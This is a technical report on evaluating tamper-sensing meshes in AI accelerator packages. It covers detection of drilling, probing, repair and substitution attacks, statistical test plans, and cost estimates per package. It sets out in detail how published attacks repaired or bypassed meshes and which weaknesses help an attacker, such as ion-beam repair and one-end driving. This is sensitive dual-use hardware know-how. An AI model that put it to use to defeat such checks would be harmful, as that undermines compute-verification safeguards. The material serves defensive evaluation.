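Noise alone can cause false alarms because the monitor takes so many readings. The capacitance circuit takes about 3,300 readings a second, so a limit that noise exceeds once in 1,000 readings would produce about three false alarms every second. If the noise follows a normal distribution, limiting a fleet of 10,000 accelerators to one false alarm a year would require a limit of about eight times the typical noise, or 14 fF, which is still only half the capacitance of one crossing in the cover. Real noise has more outliers than a normal distribution, so it is safer to require several abnormal readings in a row, as Götte and Scheuermann do before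 they trigger a wipe. Three consecutive readings beyond five times the noise would almost never occur by chance, and the alarm would come at most about 115 ms after the damage. Requiring repeated readings doesn't prevent false alarms from a trace that has cracked from wear.

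## Testing the mesh against drilling, repair and bypass

An evaluator needs to know how often a mesh misses an attack, including one where the attacker repairs the damage afterwards. Two research groups have published directly relevant results. Immler and colleagues drilled into their capacitive cover and repaired some of the holes. Götte and Scheuermann touched and soldered meshes while a TDR circuit monitored them. Both groups worked with circuit-board materials, so their results need some adjustment before they apply to a package.

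### Drilling into the capacitive cover

Before attacking any covers, Immler and colleagues measured 115 of them to check whether some places varied less than others from unit to unit. An attacker who knew of such a place could drill there and lose less of the key. Only two of the 128 capacitance differences varied noticeably less. The averages of these two were near the end of the circuit's measuring range, which cut off part of the variation, and the researchers planned to correct this in the next layout. An attacker who destroyed one value but knew all those around it would still face about 3.1 bits of uncertainty.

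The researchers then attacked several covers with a rotary hobby tool on a stand, using drill bits from 0.1 to 1.0 mm. The continuity check would have caught a severed electrode immediately, so they switched it off to see what the capacitance measurements could detect alone. They averaged 200 readings before and after each attack to reduce noise.

A 0.3 mm hole has to cut at least one driven electrode and one receiving electrode. The pair containing the driven electrode contributes 16 capacitance differences, the receiving electrode contributes to eight, and one difference belongs to both sets. The hole should therefore change at least

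16 + 8 − 1 = 23

of the 128 values. At 3.46 bits of min-entropy each, this destroys about 80 bits. A machine testing a billion candidates per second would need about 38 million years to search them all.

| Attack | Electrodes cut | Capacitance differences afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole near the driven end of an electrode | 2 | All but one changed |
| 0.3 mm hole near the middle of an electrode | 2 | 47 changed |
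| Two 0.3 mm holes | 3 | Almost all changed |
| 0.33 mm hole through two neighbouring receiving electrodes | 3 | Large changes throughout |
| The hole in the first row widened to 0.33 mm, cutting both electrodes of a driven pair | 3 | Smaller changes than before, still detectable |
| 5 mm hole, then repaired | 4 | 18 changed |
| 0.3 mm hole, then repaired | 2 | 8 changed |

In all seven attacks, the separate measurement of each capacitor's full value also revealed the damage.

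The first two rows differ because the circuit drives each electrode from one end only, so a cut disconnects more of the electrode the closer it is to that end. The researchers suggest measuring from both ends in a later version.

Widening the first hole made it harder to detect. The largest changes in capacitance fell from more than 132 fF to about 53 fF, because both electrodes had lost about the same length and the effects partly cancelled. An evaluator therefore can't test only the smallest hole and assume that larger ones are easier to detect.

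Immler and colleagues also state that a 0.2 mm hole is certain to cut at least one electrode. The geometry of straight, crossing traces doesn't support this. With traces and gaps of 100 µm, a 0.2 mm hole centred on a gap in both layers leaves half the width of each neighbouring trace intact. A hole at a random position severs a trace in at least one layer about three times in four.

### What the repairs restored

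The 5 mm hole was wide enough for a probe that records a chip's electromagnetic emissions. The researchers placed the hole so that it cut only four electrodes, then reconnected them with very thin copper wire. Eighteen values were still wrong, more than the planned error correction could fix, so the device could not have recovered its key.

The 18 values represent about 62 bits. A machine testing a billion candidates per second would need about 146 years to try every combination, and a thousand such machines would need about 53 days. The real search could be much shorter, because a damaged value still gives some information about the original. If an attacker knew that each value had moved by at most two intervals in either direction, there would be five possibilities for each and 5¹⁸, or about 3.8 × 10¹², combinations in total. One machine could test those in about an hour.

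The repaired 0.3 mm hole changed only eight values, or about 28 bits, which the same machine could search in under a second. But the attacker would first have to capture the cover's measurements through that hole, and the researchers did not know how anyone could do this.

Eight wrong values also leave little margin for the error-correcting code. The code has to correct errors caused by temperature, which typically affect fewer than three to five values. An attacker who started the device at the temperature of the original factory measurement would cause few of these errors, so the code could instead correct some of the errors caused by the damage.

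The full capacitance values revealed both repairs, so the cover's resistance to repair depended heavily on this second measurement. But the measurement is used only for a yes-or-no check, which an attacker who reached the monitoring chip might disable. The researchers are considering using the full values in the key derivation too, so that a repair that changed them would produce the wrong key even if the check were disabled.

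### Help for the attacker, and attacks left untried

The repaired 5 mm hole was easier to make than it would be on a finished product. The researchers had opened the target chip's casing before mounting the cover, and they left out the heat sink and potting that a product would normally have. They reconnected the driven electrodes from outside, but they reconnected the receiving electrodes from inside, before assembly. A real attacker would have to reach the receiving layer through the driven one. For the repaired 0.3 mm hole, the researchers chose the position using that cover's actual values.

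They also knew the whole design and could disable any check that got in their way, yet some of the attacks still took several attempts. However, a well-funded attacker would have better tools than a rotary hobby drill and far more time to practise.

Immler and colleagues discuss several other attacks without carrying them out:

- prying the cover open or removing it intact, then measuring it with a different circuit
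- opening the device, altering a chip and reassembling everything convincingly
- patching a hole with material from another cover, which they could not try because their laser did not cut the flexible board
- probing the electrodes while the monitor is running
- dissolving the materials with chemicals

They give reasons to expect most of these attacks to be difficult. For example, the finest probes add more than 20 fF of capacitance, about three times the width of one interval in the key derivation. But these arguments concern an unfinished assembly, so an evaluator would have to test them on a sealed one. The chemical attack matters especially for a package because adhesive holds its seams together.

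### Probing and soldering with a TDR monitor watching

Götte and Scheuermann tested rigid four-layer circuit boards with four meshes each, two on each side. The boards plugged into the measuring circuit through connectors at their corners. Each of the roughly 120 specimens had a barcode, which the researchers scanned to link the data to the right specimen. Each series of measurements included calibration runs with the specimen disconnected, followed by 12 sets of readings that recorded the mean and standard deviation at every point.

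A simple classifier then looked for changes in the echoes. The attacks included touching the mesh with an oscilloscope probe and soldering to it under a microscope. In their abstract, Götte and Scheuermann report that the classifier missed none of these attacks. According to Hackaday, the circuit could also distinguish copies of the same mesh, so an attacker could not simply substitute an identical board.

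The abstract gives neither the number of attacks nor the false-alarm rate. The number of attacks can't be inferred from the 120 specimens, because some presumably served as untouched references and others may have undergone several tests. The false-alarm rate matters just as much, because a classifier that always raised the alarm would also never miss an attack. PNNL's work on tamper-indicating cables uses both the probability of detection and the false-alarm rate. An evaluator could use the published raw data to count the attacks of each type and try stricter or looser thresholds.

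How well the specimens represent real products is less of a concern. In his survey, jaseg concluded that meshes made with ordinary circuit-board processes are a good stand-in for commercial ones. That conclusion does not extend to a package substrate, whose traces are several times finer.

### How much zero misses can prove

Suppose that each attack has the same probability p of escaping detection, independently of the others. The chance of detecting all n attacks is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, a run of n detections rules out every miss rate above the value that satisfies

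(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a mesh detects all 60 attacks in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049, so it could still miss nearly 5% of such attacks. For tests of more than about 20 attacks with no misses, 3/n is a good approximation of this bound, where n is the number of attacks.

Tests of radio-based tamper sensors show how to collect this many trials. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues used a robot to push needles through a grid of holes in a metal case. The robot moved in steps of 0.01 mm, so the researchers could repeat each attack exactly. In an empty box, the system detected needles only 0.1 mm thick that went in 16 mm. In a running server, the researchers demonstrated reliable detection over ten days with needles 1 mm thick that went in 40 mm. A mesh inside a package could likewise be less sensitive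 in a working data centre than on a quiet laboratory bench.

The follow-up study, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tested a 0.3 mm needle at 250 positions in a desktop computer. The researchers set the alarm threshold at the largest deviation they had measured without a needle. With 7 GHz of bandwidth, the system missed no needles, but in one 20 MHz band it missed 77.2% of them. A single change to the monitor can invalidate earlier test results, so the evaluator should test the monitor that will ship.

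| Attacks, all detected | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence | Corresponding test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | The repaired holes in the capacitive cover |
| 7 | 35% | All the listed attacks on the capacitive cover |
| 30 | 9.5% | |
| 60 | 4.9% | |
| 120 | 2.5% | The TDR monitor, if each specimen had undergone one attack |
| 250 | 1.2% | The needle positions in the radio test with 7 GHz of bandwidth |
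| 299 | 1.0% | |

The first row matters most for judging resistance to repair. A mesh that misses most repairs of that kind could still have detected the two in the test.

These bounds assume independent trials, but several holes in the same package share its defects and its monitor. If an evaluator drills six holes in each of ten packages and results within a package have a correlation of 0.2, the 60 holes are worth only

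60/(1 + 5 × 0.2) = 30

independent trials, and the bound rises to 9.5%. Spreading the holes over more packages gives better evidence.

The bounds also apply only to attacks like those tested. A real attacker looks for the best position and method, and may find a combination that works nearly every time. An evaluation therefore needs both random trials, to measure how often attacks succeed, and a skilled team that searches for weaknesses.

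### Why a resistance loop is easier to bypass

An attacker can replace part of a mesh with something that gives the same readings, or repair a cut so well that the readings hardly change. The difficulty of either attack depends on how many quantities the attacker has to reproduce, and how exactly.

A monitor can measure only the resistance of a plain loop, which an attacker can reproduce with a matching resistor. The loop also responds only to changes in its own conductor, so a nearby tool or a missing shield has no effect on it.

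The capacitive cover gives 128 capacitance differences and 256 full values, which depend on both the traces and their surroundings. Immler and colleagues found that removing or disconnecting part of the grounded shield could disturb the measurement so much that it stopped working. An attacker substituting another circuit would have to match hundreds of small capacitances at once.

A TDR monitor also takes many readings from each trace. In the example substrate mesh, each of the 100 segments contains about 98 cm of trace. A pulse takes about 12 ns to travel to the far end and back, so a monitor that resolves 200 ps can distinguish about 60 points along the trace. A substitute would have to produce the right echo at every point, which a resistor would not do.

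Both methods protect better against substitution than against a small repair. A careful repair leaves most of the original mesh in place, so most readings stay correct. The repaired 0.3 mm hole left 120 of the cover's 128 differences within their intervals. Detecting a repair depends on how much it disturbs the few readings nearby, and on whether the monitor can distinguish that disturbance from noise and heat. Hackaday similarly judged that bypassing the TDR monitor is possible but would take great skill and some custom equipment.

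### What X-rays reveal

Immler and colleagues examined a cover with an X-ray system designed for finding faults in circuit boards. Its two- and three-dimensional images clearly showed the traces and a 200 µm hole, even through the solid copper shield. The researchers could not determine any of the capacitance values from the images.

A rough calculation shows how far the images would have to improve. Each capacitance difference depends on about 3,600 crossings of 27 fF each. To place the total within half an interval, or 3.35 fF, an attacker could afford a random error of about

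3.35 fF/√3,600 ≈ 0.056 fF

at each crossing, which is 0.2% of its capacitance. This means measuring the width of the 100 µm traces to roughly 0.15 µm, and the 12 µm insulation between them to about 24 nm. An error that recurred at many crossings would add up faster, so the real requirement is probably stricter.

The layout is much easier to obtain than the key, and Immler and colleagues used the same layout in every cover. They have developed a way for the monitor to connect the pieces of the mesh in a different order for each measurement, but did not include it in their circuit.

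In an X-ray image taken from above, a package's many copper layers and thousands of vias overlap, so an attacker would probably need a three-dimensional scan. At the 7 µm resolution that Roscher and colleagues used on a small part of their printed cap, a 20 µm trace would be about three pixels wide, which is probably enough to follow it. Inspectors can use the same equipment, because cut traces and foreign conductors should show up even if an attacker has filled the hole and polished the surface. This is a useful second check if the inspectors have an X-ray image of the same package from before it left the factory.

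### From a circuit board to a package

Finer traces make a repair harder to carry out but also harder to detect electrically. On average, a 0.3 mm hole in the flexible cover removes about 1.8 crossings, which lowers the capacitance by about 48 fF. A 0.1 mm hole in the example substrate removes about three crossings of at most about 1 fF each. The total loss of at most about 3 fF is less than twice the noise in one reading of the cover's circuit.

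In the cover's circuit, averaging 10 or 20 readings reduced the noise roughly by the square root of the number of readings. If that scaling held, averaging 100 readings would lower the noise to about 0.17 fF and make a loss of 3 fF easy to see. Taking 100 readings would require nearly four seconds, which is acceptable when the accelerator starts but too slow to stop a drill. The start-up check would therefore have to detect most of the careful repairs.

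TDR has a similar difficulty. A repair that adds 5 fF to a 50 Ω trace reflects only about 0.06% of a pulse with a 200 ps rise time, but about 1.3% if the rise time is 10 ps. Laboratories already use reflectometry at this scale. *T-TER* (2019), a paper on tamper-evident wiring inside chips, cites a 1999 study of TDR for finding faults in packages and later work with terahertz pulses on chips. But such fast pulses fade quickly in thin copper, so the segments would have to be shorter. The instruments are also much larger and more expensive than a monitor inside a package could be.

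The short distances inside a package favour the attacker. The researchers simplified the cover test by opening the chip in advance and leaving out the heat sink, but an accelerator's compute dies already lie bare under the lid, so an attacker would not have to expose them. The package is harder to attack in one respect, because nobody can reach the inner side of a substrate mesh, which is where the researchers reconnected the cover's mesh.

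A focused ion beam could cut and reconnect traces far finer than those in the example mesh. A typical gallium beam removes about 0.27 µm³ of silicon per nanocoulomb. At a high current of 65 nA, the beam would take about 16 hours to remove a cube of silicon 100 µm on a side. A 2 µA plasma beam would take about half an hour. These times are practical for one valuable package but slow for thousands. The beam works in a vacuum chamber, where an accelerator can't run at normal power, so the evaluator should expect this attack while the device is switched off.

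Evidence on how meshes withstand such repairs is scarce. Tuyls and colleagues showed that an ion beam disturbed their particle-filled coating, but they did not try to restore it. Microchip's *Anti-tamper Mesh* is a manufacturer's description of a mesh over the system controller and cryptographic processor of a programmable chip, not an attack test. There appears to be no published test of ion-beam repair on a mesh in a package substrate or lid.

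### A test plan for an evaluator

Most of the trials don't need working accelerators. The manufacturer can build dummy packages with the real mesh, seams and monitor, but with heaters in place of the dies. The heaters should imitate a changing workload, including cases where one die is hot and the one beside it is cool. The manufacturer can then use a smaller number of complete accelerators to test whether the tamper response erases the keys and stops the chip.

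Some samples need an evaluation mode that records an alarm without destroying anything. Otherwise, each trial would end at the first detection, and testers wouldn't learn which measurement had caused it. The manufacturer must ensure that no one can enable this mode on a shipped package.

The evaluator should set the alarm thresholds before the attacks begin, using packages excluded from later tests. Adjusting a threshold after seeing the results would make the mesh look better than it is. The plan below uses the four zones and hole diameters specified earlier: 300 µm over most of the top, 100 µm above the guarantee processor and monitor, 200 µm on the sides and 100 µm on the underside.

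| Test | Number | Power | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave packages intact while changing workload and temperature | 20 packages for 1,000 hours | On, with regular restarts | No alarms |
| Drill holes of the specified diameter at random positions | 60 per zone | On | Alarm and response before the tool reaches a protected part |
| Repeat on fresh packages | 60 per zone | Off | Refusal to start or release keys |
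| Drill at seams, corners, openings and trace ends | 10 of each | Both | No access to a protected conductor |
| Drill holes of half and two-thirds the specified diameter | 20 of each per zone | Both | No fixed limit; record the detection rate |
| Cut the mesh and repair it | 60, after practice on other samples | Mostly off | Depends on the purpose of the mesh |
| Interrupt power or change the temperature during an attack | 20 | On at first | No usable keys and no restart |

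The random holes alone require 60 trials for each combination of zone and power state, or 4 × 60 × 2 = 480 in all, ideally with one hole per package. If none escapes detection, the miss rate for each combination is below 4.9% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 trials per combination, or 2,392 in all. Any hole of the specified diameter must sever a trace, so even one miss points to a defect in the mesh or monitor. The manufacturer should correct the defect and repeat the test on new samples. To allow one miss and still show a rate below 5%, an evaluator would have to plan for 93 trials per combination from the start.

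A robot like the one Staat and colleagues used can drill the random holes. Skilled people have to do the repairs, and they should try both conducting and non-conducting tools. As in certification, the evaluator should record the effort of developing an attack separately from the effort of carrying it out, and count practice samples as part of development. For the 60 scored repairs, the evaluator should record the working time, the equipment and the number of packages ruined.

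More than one laboratory should attempt the repairs, because one team's failure may only show that it lacked the right skill. *Inter cesti methodological and technical feedbacks on hardware devices evaluations* (2020) describes a French precedent for comparing laboratories, in which the country's evaluation laboratories used a device called WooKey as their common target. The assessment covered their methods, test plans and understanding of the device.

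How many repairs the mesh may miss depends on what it protects. If opening one package would expose a secret shared by the whole fleet, even one successful repair is a failure. An agreement that relies on inspectors can tolerate more. To open 100 packages with an even chance of causing no alarm, an attacker has to succeed each time with a probability of

0.5^(1/100) ≈ 99.3%

Even if a mesh detected only half of the repairs, a campaign involving many repairs would be practically impossible to hide, as long as inspectors learned of the alarms and the attacker could not practise until nearly every repair succeeded.

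The false-alarm requirement is the hardest to demonstrate. If twenty packages each run for 1,000 hours without an alarm, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 3 per 20,000 device-hours, or 1.3 per accelerator per year. A fleet of 10,000 accelerators could still have about 13,000 false alarms a year. The radio test ran in one server for ten days without an alarm, which is consistent with a false alarm every three or four days.

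No affordable laboratory test can close that gap. Manufacturers could instead install the monitor in an early generation of accelerators, record its alarms, and leave the destructive response disabled. If 10,000 accelerators ran for a year without a false alarm, the 95% upper confidence limit would be about three false alarms a year for a fleet of that size.

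## Estimating the added cost per package

No accelerator maker appears to sell a package with a tamper-sensing mesh, so there is no market price. A designer can estimate the cost from published prices for substrates, packaging and memory, but has to guess much of what the mesh itself adds. The estimate below is for a $35,000 accelerator of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with the same 70 × 70 mm substrate as the earlier examples. Any mesh figure without a named source is an assumption.

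### What an accelerator costs now

The first four figures in the table come from *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, in which the research institute Epoch AI modelled the B200's production cost from analysts' reports, teardowns and company accounts. The last figure is calculated from these by subtraction.

| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 GB | $2,900 |
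| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | about $1,000, range $420 to $1,700 |
| Two compute dies | $900 |
| Everything else, including the substrate | about $500 |

Nvidia reportedly sells the B200 for $30,000 to $40,000. Morgan Stanley's *Analysis of Rubin rack BOM, component content, and ODM value-added* (2026), an estimate for investors, works out to $35,000 per accelerator in the GB300 rack, which uses a later Blackwell model, and $55,000 per Rubin. Morgan Stanley estimates that the substrate costs only $100 for the GB300's accelerator and $200 for Rubin.

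### Substrate, lid and monitor

Longport's *Morgan Stanley*, a news summary of other research by the bank, gives 14 substrate layers for the B200 and 18 for Rubin. If the four extra layers accounted for the whole $100 difference in price, each would cost $25. Dividing Rubin's $200 evenly among its 18 layers gives about $11 per layer. The $25 figure is probably too high, because other changes to the substrate must account for some of the increase.

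The substrate design described earlier has two mesh layers, and each needs a matching layer on the other side of the core. These four layers cost $44 at $11 per layer, or $100 at $25 per layer. If the designer also adds a ground plane above the mesh, with its own matching layer, the six layers cost $150 at the higher price. A shortage could raise this further. Wccftech's *MSG Maker, Ajinomoto, To Raise Prices By 30%* reports that spot prices for substrates have risen by more than 30%, and a 30% increase would bring the cost of six layers to $195.

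Some substrates will fail because of the mesh. Under the earlier yield model, 91% of substrates pass at 0.005 defects per cm² if the manufacturer accepts one faulty segment. If each substrate costs $200 with its mesh, the failures add $20 to the cost of each good one. At 0.001 defects per cm², the added cost is about $1. At 0.01, 74% pass, and the added cost is $112 at shortage prices.

The meshed lid, the strip around the stiffener ring and the sealed seam are harder to price. The middle case assumes that together they add $100 per package, and the low and high cases assume $30 and $300. For comparison, Morgan Stanley's figures imply that assembling and testing a Rubin compute board, which carries two accelerators, costs $450.

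Götte and Scheuermann built their monitor from less than €10 of parts, but a monitor inside a package needs a chiplet, a small power reserve and room on the interposer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* prices CoWoS-L packaging at $17,000 per wafer. A 300 mm wafer is about 70,700 mm², so the 20 mm² under a small chiplet would cost about $5. However, if the larger interposer reduces the number per wafer from 15 to 14, each one would cost about $80 more. The estimate allows $15, $40 or $120 for the monitor.

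Enrolment means recording each mesh's reference readings, preferably at several temperatures. At an assumed $1 per minute of tester time, enrolment costs $10 if it takes ten minutes, $40 if it takes forty minutes and $150 if it takes two and a half hours. Holding a $6,400 accelerator for an extra week of temperature cycling adds about $12 in interest at 10% a year.

### Finding a defect early or late

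A mesh defect found before die attachment wastes a substrate worth about $200. One found afterwards can also waste the dies, the memory and the packaging work. Replacing an otherwise good B200 package would then cost about $6,100 ($5,900 for the first four items in the table and $200 for the substrate).

If 50 packages in a batch of 1,000 have a mesh defect, finding them all early costs $10,000, or $10 per package in the batch, while finding them all late costs $305,000, or $305 per package.

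Other packaging defects already cause this kind of loss. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of packages pass, and that the dies and memory in the rest are lost. Counterpoint Research describes the same problem in substrates with embedded components, where one defective component means scrapping the entire package.

How often mesh defects would escape early testing is unknown. If a share f of packages fails late, the cost per good package is

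$6,100 × f/(1 − f)

The three cases assume that the mesh causes an additional 0.2%, 2% and 5% of packages to fail, which adds $12, $124 and $321 to the cost per package. Even 5% would be well below the existing losses, since Epoch AI's figure of $1,000 implies that about 21% of packages already fail.

Higher memory prices would make late defects more expensive. The research firm Bernstein forecasts that HBM4 will cost $53 per GB by 2027, according to TrendForce, while Epoch AI assumes $14 to $17 per GB for the B200's memory. At $53 per GB, the 288 GB in Nvidia's B300 would cost about $15,300, and a late defect would waste more than $18,000.

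Harsh testing of bare substrates is therefore worthwhile. A manufacturer could repeatedly heat and cool each substrate so that nearly severed traces break before any dies are attached. At B200 costs, it could discard 30 good substrates for every later failure it avoided and still break even.

An accelerator can still compute if its mesh is broken. As long as some customers don't need a mesh, the manufacturer can disable the monitor and sell them the package as an ordinary one, losing little more than the cost of the mesh. A rule that required a mesh in every accelerator would remove this option.

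### Costs after the sale

The first cost to the owner is lost performance. A 1,200 W accelerator with no spare thermal margin would have to cut power by about 5% with 5 µm of silicon dioxide, or about 2% with 2 µm, according to the earlier method. Performance usually falls by less than power. The middle case assumes a 1% performance loss, worth $350 on a $35,000 device, and the high case assumes a 5% loss, worth $1,750. The low case assumes that the accelerator has spare thermal margin.

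Better cooling might avoid the loss more cheaply. According to Morgan Stanley's figures, the cooling hardware in a GB300 rack costs about $900 per accelerator, excluding the separate unit that supplies the coolant. Spending 10% more on this hardware would add about $90 per accelerator.

False alarms are the second cost. If every false alarm destroys the accelerator and 0.1% of accelerators have one each year, the expected cost is

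$35,000 × 0.001 = $35 a year

or $175 over five years. This somewhat overstates the loss in later years, when the accelerator is worth less, but it also leaves out the time the owner spends waiting for a replacement. A cracked trace or a dead monitor has the same effect, so the middle case adds another 0.1% a year for such failures.

The laboratory test proposed earlier could not confirm rates this low. At its upper limit of 1.3 false alarms per accelerator per year, the annual cost of false alarms would exceed the accelerator's price. If 10,000 accelerators ran for a year without a false alarm, the upper limit on this cost would fall to about $10 per accelerator per year.

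A faulty firmware update or a disturbance in the power supply could also trigger the response throughout a data centre at once. Destroying 10,000 accelerators would cost $350 million, so even a 1% yearly chance of this would add an expected $350 a year per accelerator, ten times the cost of the isolated alarms.

### Low, middle and high cases

The table leaves out alarms that destroy a whole fleet, because there is no basis for choosing their probability.

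| Added cost per package | Low | Middle | High | Assumption that varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra substrate layers | $44 | $100 | $195 | Four layers at $11 or $25; six at $32.50 |
| Substrates lost to mesh defects | $1 | $20 | $112 | 0.001, 0.005 or 0.01 defects per cm² |
| Lid, ring and seam | $30 | $100 | $300 | Assumed price |
| Monitor | $15 | $40 | $120 | Assumed price; one fewer interposer per wafer in the high case |
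| Enrolment and testing | $10 | $40 | $150 | 10, 40 or 150 minutes |
| Defects found late | $12 | $124 | $321 | 0.2%, 2% or 5% of packages |
| **Production subtotal** | **$112** | **$424** | **$1,198** | |
| Cooling penalty | $0 | $350 | $1,750 | 0%, 1% or 5% of performance |
| Field failures over five years | $35 | $175 | $875 | 0.02%, 0.1% or 0.5% a year |
| False alarms over five years | $35 | $175 | $1,750 | 0.02%, 0.1% or 1% a year |
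| **Total** | **$182** | **$1,124** | **$5,573** | |

In the middle and high cases, most of the cost arises after production. The high case uses the worst value in every row, which is unlikely unless the causes are related. They could be, since a poorly made mesh would lower the yield and fail more often in service.

Design and qualification are one-time costs, so their share per package depends on the number of packages. A team of 200 people at $300,000 each for a year would cost $60 million, or $60 per accelerator if spread over a million accelerators. The low case is $4 per accelerator, which assumes $20 million spread over five million accelerators, at the top of Epoch AI's range for total Blackwell shipments. The high case is $2,000, which assumes $200 million, to include changes to the compute die, and only 100,000 accelerators built for a particular agreement.

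Delaying an accelerator's release to add the mesh could cost more than engineering the mesh. Postponing the sale of a $35,000 accelerator by one month costs about $290 in interest at 10% a year. The manufacturer can avoid the delay by introducing the mesh in a later version of a product already on sale.

### Comparison with what developers might accept

Petrie and Aarne offer a rough guess at how much extra cost AI developers would tolerate for hardware that verifies their work. They suggest 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with high-level support.

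| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total per package, including one-time costs | $186 | $1,184 | $7,573 |
| Share of a $35,000 accelerator | 0.5% | 3.4% | 22% |
| Share of a GB300 rack | 0.3% | 2.1% | 14% |

If the limits are applied to the accelerator's price, the low case would be acceptable in typical scenarios and the middle case only under regulation. The high case would slightly exceed even the limit for high-level support. But Petrie and Aarne's design goal applies to the cost of the whole data centre, so the accelerator's price may be too strict a basis. Morgan Stanley estimates that a GB300 rack costs about $4 million, including its 72 accelerators, and the middle case would add 2.1% to that. However, the limits have to cover the guarantee processor and the rest of the verification system as well as the mesh.

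The comparison also assumes that the manufacturer charges only what the mesh costs to make. The B200 sells for about 5.5 times its production cost. If Nvidia applied the same markup to the mesh, the $424 production cost in the middle case would add about $2,300 to the price, and the total would rise to almost 9%. A buyer or government negotiating for meshes should therefore ask for a separate price.

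### The assumption that matters most

The total depends most on how often the tamper response destroys accelerators that nobody has attacked. Field failures and false alarms together cost between $70 and $2,625. The cooling penalty ranges from $0 to $1,750, but engineers could measure it on a prototype before production. With the other assumptions at their middle values, the total stays below 5% of the accelerator's price only if failures and false alarms destroy fewer than about 0.5% of accelerators a year.

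A reversible response would remove most of this cost. If an alarm only erased the keys, and an inspector could check and restore the accelerator for $500, losses at 0.2% a year would cost $5 over five years instead of $350. The middle total would fall to $839, or 2.4%. If $90 of better cooling also replaced the $350 performance penalty, the total would be $579, or about 1.7%. A reversible response would suit an agreement that needs only tamper evidence. If the response must be permanent, the cost depends on a false-alarm rate that nobody has measured in an accelerator.

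### When packaging capacity is short

The estimate so far counts only the production cost of each wasted package. When demand exceeds supply, a wasted package also loses the manufacturer a sale, worth $28,600 (the $35,000 price minus the $6,400 production cost). At a late-defect rate of 2%, lost sales add $584 per good package and bring the middle case to about 5%.

The scarcest component has shifted from CoWoS packaging to HBM. Epoch AI estimates that four designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used 98% of the CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025 as TSMC expanded, while their share of the HBM market rose from about 66% in 2024 to about 90% in 2025. A late mesh defect wastes both packaging capacity and memory.

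Extra mesh layers also use substrate capacity, which is becoming scarcer. Tom's Hardware's *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts critical chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the gap between substrate supply and demand will grow from about 10% in the second half of 2026 to 21% in 2027 and 42% in 2028. New factories will take time to ease the shortage. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Substrate shortages emerge as AI chip market’s new bottleneck* reports that Samsung Electro-Mechanics plans to start production at new facilities in South Korea in September 2028 and in Vietnam in June 2030.

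Tom's Hardware's *The state of ABF substrates in data center silicon in 2026* explains that each added substrate layer lengthens manufacturing. Adding four layers to Rubin's 18 would use roughly 22% more insulating film, so a factory with a fixed supply of film could make about 18% fewer substrates. Samsung Electro-Mechanics offers 22-layer substrates only as samples.

Accelerator makers would probably get the film they need. A $200 substrate goes into a $55,000 product, so they can outbid most other buyers, and the shortage would mainly affect makers of cheaper processors. Tom's Hardware's *AI demand triggers massive PCB shortage for PC makers* reports that Nvidia already has agreements with three large substrate manufacturers. But a manufacturer adding mesh layers has to reserve capacity early, because orders for advanced substrates take one and a half to two years to fill, according to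 莊 in *ABF迎史上最大缺貨潮*, a Taiwanese news report.

Putting the mesh in only one accelerator in twenty would raise film use by about 1% and let the manufacturer sell packages with defective meshes to other customers. But it would spread the design cost over a twentieth as many packages. For a product line of one million accelerators, the middle case's $60 million design cost would come to $1,200 per protected package, more than all its other costs combined.
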